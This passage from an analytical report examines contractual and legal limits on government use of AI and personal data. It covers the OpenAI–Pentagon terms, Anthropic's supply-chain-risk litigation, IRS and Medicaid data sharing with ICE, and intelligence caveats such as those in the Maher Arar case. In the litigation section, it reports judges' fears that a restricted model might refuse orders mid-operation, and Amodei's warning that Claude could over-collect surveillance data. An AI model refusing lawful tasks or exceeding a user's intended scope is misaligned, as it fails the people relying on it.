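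OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. If so, that wording is valuable. It would matter only if the rules became more permissive, because a stricter future law would bind the department anyway.

The published clauses give this claim limited support. Only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a version date, January 25, 2023. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the laws' names, and "applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law in force at the time of use. Tillipman notes that nobody can assess the freeze without the full agreement. Even if the text of a law is frozen, the government could adopt a new interpretation of it.

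### Testing the exclusion of intelligence agencies

The clauses that OpenAI quoted do not include the exclusion of the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA). OpenAI reports only that the department "affirmed" this exclusion. It says that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, while Altman wrote on X about a "follow-on modification" to the existing one, which might be easier to arrange.

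Carson doubts that the contract contains the exclusion, because that would keep the models out of pressing intelligence work on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a real exclusion would be in the contract and not just in a tweet. Mulligan told one critic that she had no obligation to share contract language, and added that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

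Even if the exclusion is binding, whether it applies depends on which office uses the system. OpenAI's published terms also contain rules for "intelligence activities", so the agreement evidently covers some intelligence work by other parts of the department.

Suppose an analyst at a regional military command, which may use the models, runs a query because a colleague at the NSA asked for it. The published summary rules out use "by" the intelligence agencies, but the analyst works for the command. One could argue that the NSA is using the models through the analyst, or that the answer is a service to the NSA, though the command would be providing that service, not OpenAI. The wording doesn't settle this case, and the department would get to interpret it first. The surveillance clause would still apply because it covers every user, and the query would probably break it if the analyst knew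 the colleague wanted to track an American.

In another case, the command uses the model to write a report for its own purposes and later sends the report to the NSA. The NSA has used a document, not OpenAI's services, so the exclusion almost certainly does not apply. The surveillance clause is little help because it restricts what people do with "the AI system", and the command may have had a proper reason for using it. If the NSA then relies on the report to monitor an American, OpenAI's published terms do not restrict it, though other laws may.

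A secondment is harder to classify. Suppose an NSA officer joins the command for a year, gets an account and uses the model. If she takes her orders from the command and does its work, the command is the user, and nothing in the published wording excludes her because of her permanent employer. If she also runs queries for the NSA, the agency is arguably using the system through its own employee. That argument is stronger here than for the helpful analyst, but her account would look the same whether or not she ran those queries. Unless someone records who asked for each query, OpenAI's cleared staff would have trouble telling which organization it was for. Some military offices are also hard to classify. The same officer has traditionally led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, a combatant command that is not itself an intelligence agency.

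The contract could settle the query and the secondment by excluding use "by, for or at the request of" the named agencies and specifying whether the exclusion covers their seconded staff. Finished reports are harder to cover, because OpenAI would have to restrict whom a military command may inform. The Pentagon would have good reason to refuse, since a command may urgently need to share a warning with the NSA.

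### Limits by type of customer

Other suppliers have restricted whole classes of customer, but Anthropic refused federal law enforcement contractors in September 2025 because of the tasks they proposed, such as surveillance of US citizens. A contractor for the same agency could presumably still have used Claude to edit a budget memo. This limit is narrower than a ban on police customers and harder to check, because Anthropic would need to know what the contractor was doing.

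Amazon's earlier restriction applied to one class of customer and one technology. In June 2020 the company announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition technology, part of its Rekognition image analysis service. It extended the moratorium indefinitely in 2021. The Justice Department's 2023 inventory of AI uses nevertheless listed an early-stage FBI project involving Rekognition.

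The entry does not establish that Amazon or the FBI broke the moratorium. "Police" may mean local departments or anyone who investigates crimes, and only the broader meaning plainly includes the FBI. Rekognition can also recognize objects, and the inventory described a plan to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and other identifying information. A pause on face recognition would not cover a search for weapons, though "identifying information" is vague enough to include faces. The moratorium's wording could therefore allow the project, even though it might well surprise someone who heard in 2020 that Amazon had stopped selling Rekognition to the police.

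A customer limit is easier to check than a purpose limit, because the supplier can usually verify who is opening an account but may never learn the purpose of a query. However, that check doesn't control who else receives the results once the customer has them.

### Who should decide what is allowed

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a program, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

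Military planners also object on practical grounds that a supplier's rule could get in the way during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

Anthropic argues partly that the law is out of date. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, a law that lets an agency buy location records may have seemed tolerable when analysts could study only a few people at a time, but a model could go through the records of millions. That use may be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it.

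Amodei also argued that Anthropic knew its product's weaknesses. He said Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and might collect more information about Americans in surveillance than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an Anthropic executive's account that the government did not dispute. But he said other vendors had never raised them.

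The reliability argument seems strongest for weapons, where the developer may know about failures that a general does not. It is less persuasive for surveillance, since many people would object even more to a model that did it perfectly. The case for restricting surveillance therefore rests mainly on the argument that the law is outdated, which supports passing new legislation but does not explain why a company should fill the gap in the meantime.

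A fixed limit that the supplier announces before the sale leaves elected officials free to buy something else, so the accountability argument does not show that the Pentagon must be able to use every product for every lawful purpose. The California court treated the freedom to buy elsewhere as undisputed. The case for a government override is much stronger when a supplier wants to make decisions during an operation, or when no other product will do. Tillipman would prefer that Congress and the courts, rather than either party to a contract, settle these questions.

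### Two rulings under two statutes

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the product was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The department then acted against it under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge those actions in two different courts.

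| | California district court, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the 2018 supply-chain act |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was the cause |
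| Notice | Anthropic was entitled to a chance to respond beforehand | A chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2–1 |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. The California court noted that Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the risk under the older law as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". A company that openly states its terms does not fit well on that list. The court also found that the department and outside cloud companies tested each new model before approving it.

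The D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 act requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into each version of Claude, and the department will need new versions, so the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse an order. They had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition.

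That reading of "manipulate" could apply to almost any developer that trains its models to refuse requests. It might fit OpenAI even better, because OpenAI says it can update the safeguards on its cloud while the Pentagon is using the models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought neighboring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If her warning is right, suppliers have a strong reason to prefer limits like OpenAI's, which refer to existing law, over limits like Anthropic's, which can forbid lawful uses.

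The courts disagreed about free speech for reasons the statutes do not explain. The appeals court relied on timing, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it contracts, and the department acted only after the talks collapsed. The California court emphasized the memo in which Michael justified the designation and counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" toward the risk. Both accounts are plausible, particularly since Anthropic's final refusal was a public statement, but the memo is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the contract mattered.

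The courts also saw the Venezuela episode differently. The D.C. Circuit saw it as a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an operation, one that left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The California court pointed out that Amodei had told the department, before the department acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use. Apparently, an originator can create doubt about its product by asking how its limit applies, even if it then approves the use.

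The California ruling did not undo the exclusion under the 2018 act, which remains in place. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

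*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a pending defense bill would stop the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. If the bill amended only the older law, the Pentagon could still use the 2018 act against suppliers that insist on limits.

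## Purpose limits when one agency gives data to another

Under an "any lawful use" contract, only the law limits the agency. Many laws on personal data rest on purpose limitation, the principle that nobody may use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

Lawyers decide whether a new purpose is compatible by comparing it with the old one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lists the factors to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context of the collection, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards, such as encryption. A tax office that used home addresses to pursue unpaid tax would easily pass this test. It would probably fail if it gave the addresses to officers planning deportations, because the purposes are unrelated and the consequences severe. European law still lets a legislature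 authorize an incompatible use, for example to prevent crime, if the measure is necessary and proportionate.

Purpose limitation differs from consent because it applies even when people have no choice about giving their data. It protects people who file tax returns, for example, even though they are required to file. It also differs from secrecy because it restricts how information may be used, not just who may know it. A hospital billing clerk is allowed to see a patient's address, but she breaks the purpose limit if she uses it to help plan an immigration raid.

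### The Privacy Act's ban and its exceptions

The main US law on the subject, the Privacy Act of 1974, covers federal databases from which an agency retrieves records by a person's name or another identifier. An agency may not disclose such a record to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. Most of the exceptions are narrow, such as those for court orders and the census, but two allow a lot of sharing between agencies.

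One exception is for law enforcement. The head of the agency that wants a record must request it in writing, specifying which part the agency needs and the civil or criminal enforcement activity it is for.

The other is for a "routine use", a use for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". To create one, an agency must describe the use, the kinds of recipients and their purposes in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow 30 days for comments. It must also tell people about its routine uses when it asks them for information. It can then disclose records for that use without asking anyone's permission.

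So the agency that wants to share data writes its own exception. For example, a housing agency that collects addresses to pay rent subsidies could publish a routine use that covers disclosure to any federal agency enforcing any law. Unless someone successfully challenged that routine use, little would remain of the original ban. Courts can reject a use as incompatible. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), the Third Circuit required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the purposes of collecting and disclosing a record.

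But such challenges are hard to bring. The Privacy Act does not authorize courts to block an unlawful disclosure, and it provides damages only for an intentional or willful violation that caused a financial loss. It also protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out most of the people ICE is looking for. Opponents of data sharing usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency actions that are unlawful or arbitrary.

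In 1988, Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare whole databases to check who is eligible for benefits or to recover money. The agencies must sign an agreement that states the purpose, legal authority and expected results of the match, and limits how long the recipient may keep the data and with whom it may share it. A board inside each agency must approve the agreement, which expires after 18 months unless renewed. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it must verify the information and give the person a chance to contest it.

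These matching rules restrict what happens to data after an agency shares it, but they do not cover a match made to find people for deportation, because that neither checks eligibility nor recovers money. They therefore give more protection to a citizen who might lose a benefit than to an immigrant whose address goes to ICE.

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, that required agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, allow sharing and consolidation across agencies, and remove guidance that hindered this. The order cannot override a statute, but agencies write their own guidance and routine uses, and the order pressured them to loosen both.

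### What the tax code requires of a request

A stricter law, section 6103 of the tax code, makes tax data confidential except where the code itself allows disclosure. After the Watergate scandal exposed the executive branch's abuse of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies unless they met stringent conditions (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

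ICE relied on an exception for crimes unrelated to tax, section 6103(i)(2). An agency using it must make a written request that gives:

- the taxpayer's name and address
- the tax years concerned
- the legal authority for the investigation or proceeding
- the specific reason why the information may be relevant

The IRS may then disclose the information only to employees "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal investigation or proceeding, and they may use it only for that purpose. Most deportation cases are civil and do not qualify, so ICE must be investigating a suspected crime, such as returning to the country after a deportation.

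ICE must supply a person's address in order to get one. According to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026), ICE might have an old address and want a current one, and the requirement ensures that it has already identified a particular person. An agency cannot ask for the addresses of everyone who fits a description.

In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem signed an agreement that let ICE submit names and addresses for the IRS to check against its records. The acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest. Immigrant groups challenged the agreement, arguing that Congress never meant the exception to be used to obtain only addresses, much less on a mass scale.

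In February 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the plaintiffs in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, holding that the IRS must disclose an address when it receives a valid request. The exception does not cover "taxpayer return information", broadly what taxpayers themselves file, but it specifies that a taxpayer's identity, which includes the address, does not count as such information. The court reviewed only the agreement's text, which repeated the statute's conditions, and not how the IRS had applied it.

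### The 47,289 addresses

In summer 2025 ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that if a name and taxpayer number matched its records, the IRS released the address it held without comparing it with the one ICE had supplied. The IRS required only that ICE's address field contain a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a zip code. The number did not have to be a real zip code, according to the D.C. Circuit opinion quoted in Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026). Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address".

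The IRS released 47,289 addresses, for about 3.7% of the people on the list. It had matched 42,695 of them by taxpayer number and the rest by a second method.

The government told the trial judge that all of these addresses went to one ICE employee. The plaintiffs, led by the Center for Taxpayer Rights, argued that one person could not be personally engaged in so many investigations, and that the law did not let the IRS give data to a liaison or analyst to pass along at ICE's discretion. The government replied that an officer's direct, personal work on a case could begin with a broad look at an agency's data.

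These requests were for the home addresses of individual suspects, though that description might fit a search for patterns in a fraud ring. If one investigator could handle 200 such cases at once, ICE would need 6,400 investigators to cover its list. The requirement is valuable because it doesn't scale. It ties each disclosure to someone who is working on the case and can answer for how the data is used.

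The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on November 21, accepted the plaintiffs' argument. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly held that "personally" and "directly" ruled out passive roles such as relaying information. She suspended the policy and barred the IRS from disclosing more information to ICE under the exception unless it strictly complied with the exception's terms. The IRS also had to notify the court in advance, though it could do so under seal to protect investigations.

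In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests had lacked a sufficient address. It estimated that this affected less than 5% of the released records, or fewer than about 2,400. Later that month Judge Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times". The numbers differ because the IRS counted only the requests whose addresses were inadequate, while the judge counted every address released without the required check. Her count seems the better measure of whether the safeguard worked, because the IRS did not know which requests were valid when it answered them.

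On September 8, 2026, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously affirmed the order. The government had argued, citing *Centro*, that there was no final policy for a court to review. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that Judge Patricia Millett called the IRS's sworn account of the process "exhibit A" at the hearing. The panel found that the procedure departed from the April agreement, so it was a separate policy that the court could review. The panel also found that the procedure likely broke the law because it did not require the taxpayer's address or limit disclosure to people working on the case. Public Citizen, which brought the *Centro* lawsuit, says ICE could also omit the reason the information was relevant.

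The two decisions are consistent. The IRS can still give ICE addresses if it checks each request, and it could presumably design a lawful procedure for doing so. That procedure would be far slower, and the delay is probably most of the protection that section 6103 offers an individual suspect.

### Medicaid data and the duty to share

Patient data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, had weaker legal protection, though agencies had made broader promises about its use. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the program's federal administrator, had a longstanding policy of using patients' personal information only to run its health programs. ICE had publicly committed since at least 2013 not to use such data for immigration enforcement. CMS began sharing it with ICE anyway in June 2025. A formal agreement followed in July, and CMS appeared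 to have given ICE access to all its data on every Medicaid patient, including citizens.

After twenty states sued, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (August 12, 2025) blocked the sharing. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the agencies had probably violated the APA because they reversed a policy that states, doctors and patients relied on and did not consider the consequences. He did not find the sharing itself illegal, and his ruling suggested that the government could win next time if it explained its decision.

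It did so that fall. In December, Chhabria partly changed course in a second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Under a law passed by Congress, information in federal records about noncitizens' identity and location "shall be made available" on request to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. CMS therefore had to share certain basic data, regardless of its earlier policy. The states, by then 22, argued that the Privacy Act and health privacy rules prevented this, but both have exceptions for law enforcement.

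The order still limits sharing while the case continues. For the plaintiff states, CMS may share only the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people who are not lawfully in the country. If CMS cannot separate these from other data, such as health records or details about citizens, it may not share any of the data. Chhabria called the new policies "totally unclear" about what else ICE could obtain, and the government had contradicted itself on whether ICE could obtain data about citizens.

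CMS then improperly shared data on millions of people with ICE in January 2026. The states asked the court in March to enforce its order, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that at a hearing on April 30 the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until the judge clarified the order. Court filings in July revealed that ICE had already passed the improperly shared data to Palantir. Palantir is the contractor behind ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. The company said it had purged the dataset, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*.

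Part of the dispute was over who is "lawfully" in the country. On September 3 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also skeptical of giving ICE data on people with temporary protection from deportation, including those who arrived as children, and told the two sides to negotiate terms. In another case, a New York judge declined to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

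### Why the tax limit held better

ICE wanted much the same thing from both agencies, a current address, yet the law treated the two requests differently.

| | Tax data | Medicaid data |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of the limit | Section 6103 | Agency policy and general privacy law |
| Who can loosen it | Congress | The agencies, with a reasoned explanation |
| Sharing for civil deportation | Not under the exception ICE used | Allowed for basic data |
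| What the request must show | A named person, an address and a criminal investigation | That the data concerns people ICE is entitled to ask about |
| Noncitizens | Protected like other taxpayers | Outside the Privacy Act unless permanent residents |

A 1952 law requires agencies to give Homeland Security information about noncitizens' locations. It covers "any records" of any federal agency, which on its face includes the IRS. But section 6103 of the tax code prevails under the usual rules for conflicting statutes because it is later, more specific and permits disclosure only where the code provides for it. The Privacy Act could not protect Medicaid data in the same way because its exceptions allow disclosure for law enforcement.

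Specific conditions are also easier to enforce, because a judge can see whether a request contains an address, while judges can reasonably disagree about whether two purposes are compatible. The tax code also makes it a crime for federal employees to willfully disclose information unlawfully. Even so, the IRS sent 47,289 addresses before a court stepped in.

A strong limit at one agency does little to protect information that another agency holds under a weaker limit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent* summarizes allegations that ICE obtained tens of thousands of immigrants' addresses from the Social Security Administration in February 2025, before the IRS and ICE signed their agreement.

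### Data that has already moved

Kollar-Kotelly's order could stop the IRS from sending more addresses, but ICE was not a party to her case and already had 47,289 of them. On February 5, 2026, Judge Indira Talwani of the federal court in Massachusetts barred ICE and Homeland Security from viewing, using, copying, distributing or relying on the tax information they had already received (*Memorandum & Order*, 2026). Chhabria's orders likewise covered Medicaid data the department had already acquired.

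An order of this kind can bar an agency from using data it already holds. A judge can also order the agency to block access to the data, delete it, or disclose who has received it. A federal injunction binds the parties' employees and agents, and others who knowingly help them violate it, so it can reach a contractor such as Palantir.

Deletion is much less effective against derived products. An agent might already have copied an address from the tax file into a case record, where it looks like any other address, or used it to find a person who has since been deported. Deleting the file would not remove the copied address or reverse the deportation. Palantir said it purged the Medicaid dataset, but addresses from it may remain in ICE's own records. The D.C. Circuit recognized this problem when it upheld the advance notice requirement, writing that unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult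 or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

Damages may deter some unlawful disclosures. A taxpayer can claim at least $1,000 for each one, or about $43 million for 42,695 addresses. But the taxpayer would first have to find out about the disclosure and be willing to sue while ICE was looking for them. The government can also avoid liability if an employee misread section 6103 in good faith. The D.C. Circuit's warning that the IRS is now "on notice twice over" should make that defense harder to use.

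### The German re-collection test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applies a more general test for when data may be used for a new purpose. In April 2016 it ruled on the surveillance powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office, which included wiretapping, bugging homes and secretly searching computers. The court treated every change of purpose as a new intrusion into people's rights that needs its own statutory basis and justification.

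It then asked whether the state could lawfully collect this data again for the new purpose, by comparably intrusive means. If police may bug a home only to prevent the gravest harms, another agency may not use the recordings to investigate shoplifting. The data must also provide a specific lead for investigating a particular matter, so an agency may not take it just in case it proves useful. The rules are stricter for data from bugged homes and searched computers, where the new use must generally meet the same threshold of danger as the original surveillance. An agency that keeps using its own data for the same task, to protect the same interests, does not have to meet the re-collection test.

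The court was dealing with covert surveillance, so applying its test to US tax records is only an exercise. ICE is a different agency with a different task, so the purpose has clearly changed. The IRS obtains addresses by requiring people to file returns, under threat of penalties. The next question is whether the government could use comparable means for the new purpose, by requiring suspected immigration offenders to report their addresses for a criminal investigation. US law already requires most noncitizens to report a change of address to the immigration authorities. An address is also far less intimate than a recorded conversation, so a moderately serious crime might justify collecting it. A single request about a named person suspected of returning after a deportation would therefore probably pass.

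The file of 1.28 million names would almost certainly fail the German test. Nobody reviewed the requests individually, and some lacked a usable address, so the IRS could not have known whether each disclosure would advance a specific investigation. The result is much the same as under section 6103, although the German test concerns the investigation rather than the paperwork.

The same test would probably also allow ICE to obtain many addresses, but not medical records, from Medicaid if it had a specific lead on each person. This exposes a weakness in the test, which depends on whether the state could *lawfully* collect the data again, not on whether it would succeed. A person in the country illegally may give a clinic an address that they would never give ICE. They may do so because CMS promised that ICE would not see it, and such promises count for little under the test.

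The test also depends on good records, because after several transfers an agency cannot apply it without knowing how the state first obtained the data. Germany's revised police law of 2018 therefore requires the Federal Criminal Police Office to label personal data with the means used to collect it.

### The case for sharing

The government's strongest argument is that Congress has already decided much of this. It made unlawful reentry a crime, required agencies to share noncitizens' locations, and included an exception for criminal enforcement in the tax code. On this view, officials who refuse to share the data are obstructing the law. In defending its new Medicaid policy, ICE argued that people unlawfully in the country had little or no legitimate interest in hiding their whereabouts from immigration officers, particularly since the law typically requires them to provide that information.

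The Justice Department has made a similar case against Talwani's order in the First Circuit. It argues that the order is hindering criminal law enforcement (Sikes, 2026, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*) and that the groups who sued lack standing (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). At the hearing in October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the criminal exception could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns (Law360, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

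Fraud detection is a separate argument for sharing data, and in some ways a better one. Agencies that cannot compare records may pay benefits to dead people, or pay the same person twice under different names. But the 1988 matching rules exist for this purpose. An agency checking eligibility can often ask another for a yes or no without obtaining the whole record, and it rarely needs to give ICE anyone's address. Fraud detection therefore justifies some sharing but does little to justify the transfers in these two cases.

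The main reply to the government is that sharing can damage the program that collected the data. If immigrants fear that filing a tax return will help ICE find them, some will stop filing, and the Treasury will lose revenue. In a brief filed through the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, 115 members of Congress argue that Congress made tax data confidential partly to encourage voluntary compliance. For Medicaid, Chhabria found evidence that using the data for immigration enforcement could significantly disrupt the program. California's attorney general pointed out, in *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026), that people had enrolled understanding that the state would use their data only to run the program.

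The size of these effects is uncertain, and a government could reasonably decide that enforcement matters more. But where Congress has set the limit, that decision belongs to Congress. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the claim that Kollar-Kotelly's order hampered investigations, saying "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court". Congress could amend section 6103 to let ICE request addresses in bulk or use them in civil deportation cases, but it has not done so.

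## Conditions that the originator attaches to shared intelligence

Purpose limitation restricts what people do with data, but intelligence services also restrict who may receive it next. Under originator control, a recipient may not pass material on without the consent of the service that supplied it, whatever the purpose. If Canadian police gave the FBI a report on a terrorism suspect, for example, the FBI would need the Canadian police's consent to forward it to US immigration officials, even those working on the same case.

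Intelligence services call this condition the third-party rule. A third party is anyone except the supplier and the recipient, and often includes other agencies of the recipient's own government. A written caveat is the text on a document that states the condition. Many caveats also restrict how the recipient may use the material, for example by allowing its use for intelligence but not in court proceedings, because a limit on sharing does not stop the recipient from misusing it.

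An advantage of originator control over a purpose limit is that the originator can judge each request as it comes and need not foresee every misuse. But asking for consent takes time, and a service can refuse it to keep its mistakes from a court or an oversight body. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many officials blamed such barriers to sharing for keeping agencies from putting separate warnings together. An order that President Obama signed in December 2009 reversed the default inside the US government. An agency may now generally pass another agency's classified material to a third US agency without asking, unless the originator has marked it as requiring consent. The usual marking is ORCON, short for "originator controlled".

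### Markings that carry over into new documents

US classification rules also cover derived products. An analyst who quotes, paraphrases or summarizes a classified document must carry its markings into the new one, a practice called derivative classification. Each paragraph of a classified document normally has its own marking. A new paragraph based on a secret report is secret too, however thoroughly the analyst rewords it, while one based only on a newspaper stays unclassified. ORCON markings carry over in the same way. The whole document takes the highest level of any paragraph and the latest declassification date of any source. The analyst also lists her sources and identifies herself, so an inspector can trace a marking back to its origin.

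Few other limits still apply once information has been paraphrased. Jewitt and colleagues found that license labels with use bans rarely pass even from a model to an application. A developer who drops a license label usually faces no consequences, but an analyst who drops a classification marking can lose her clearance and her job, and in serious cases go to prison. The marking rule also applies to the information itself, so she must still follow it when she starts a new file.

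The same penalties encourage analysts to overclassify. Overclassification rarely ends a career, so analysts who are unsure tend to choose the higher level. That suits the originator but keeps useful information from people who need it.

Markings also apply only to written material. If an officer reads a marked report and then watches an address listed in it, the officer has produced no document to mark, although separate rules on evidence "derived from" surveillance may apply if the case reaches court.

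### Maher Arar and the missing caveats

In 2001 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had a sensible policy on caveats, but one of its units did not follow it. Justice Dennis O'Connor, who led the public inquiry, described the consequences in *Analysis and Recommendations* (2006).

The unit, Project A-O Canada, was investigating Abdullah Almalki, an Ottawa man whom the authorities suspected of links to al-Qaeda but never charged. In October 2001 its officers saw him meet Maher Arar, a citizen of Canada and Syria, at a café and walk with him in the rain. They considered Arar a person of interest who might be a useful witness, but never a suspect.

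RCMP policy required officers to screen information for relevance, reliability and personal details before sharing it, and to attach a caveat requiring recipients to get the RCMP's consent before passing it on. But after September 11, headquarters explained its new arrangement with US agencies by word of mouth. By the time the instructions reached the unit, its managers understood that "caveats were down". They also thought they could give the Americans other agencies' documents without asking, even documents with caveats.

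In a letter that fall, the unit asked US Customs to watch for Arar and his wife at the border and described them, with no basis, as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. In April 2002 it gave US agencies three CDs containing its entire investigative database, including that letter, without attaching any caveats. The CDs also contained documents from Canada's intelligence service and customs agency, whose caveats required consent that nobody had requested. Yet when the unit wanted to use American information in search warrant applications, it asked the Americans first.

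The FBI had accepted one condition, acknowledging in a February 2002 letter that it would need to make a formal treaty request before using the material in a criminal prosecution. The letter did not mention deportation or sharing with other agencies.

On September 26, 2002, US officials detained Arar as he changed planes in New York. On October 7 the immigration service ruled that he was a member of al-Qaeda, and the next day US officials flew him to Jordan. By October 9 he was in Syria, where military intelligence officers tortured him. Syria held him for almost a year. O'Connor found no evidence that Arar had committed a crime or threatened Canada's security. He concluded that US officials had very likely relied on the RCMP's information, but could not be certain because the United States declined to give evidence.

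Some people told the inquiry that caveats would have made no difference, because the Americans would have done as they liked. O'Connor replied that this was possible but "far from certain". He acknowledged that caveats are not legally enforceable, but argued that a clear written condition leaves less room for excuses and that a service that ignores one may get less information in future.

Caveats might also have failed to save Arar because a requirement for consent protects people only when the originator knows what the recipient is planning. On October 3 the Americans sent the RCMP questions about him and said they might use the answers to remove him from the United States. The RCMP replied the next day, this time with a caveat and accurate information, including that it could not link him to al-Qaeda. The Canadian officers assumed that he would go to Zurich, where his flight had come from,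 or home to Canada. If the Americans had asked to use the earlier files for his "removal", the RCMP might well have made the same assumption and agreed.

Screening would probably have helped more, because it could have removed the false description before anyone in Washington read it. The RCMP also missed a late chance to limit the damage on October 4, when its reply neither extended the new caveat to the earlier files nor withdrew the extremist label.

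O'Connor recommended that the RCMP keep its caveat policy and follow it strictly. The *List of Recommendations Arising from Factual Inquiry* adds that a caveat should state who may use the information, what restrictions apply, and whom to contact to change them. It also calls for an independent body to review the RCMP's information sharing. Such a body could not check what the United States does with the information Canada sends. According to IRPP, a Canadian research institute, US authorities refused to take Arar off their terrorist watch list despite repeated Canadian requests.

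### Section 702 and its court

Caveats rely on trust between services, but US law puts one large collection of intercepted messages under a court's supervision. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with the help of US communications companies and without a separate court order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) estimated that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025. The government also collects the messages that Americans send to those targets.

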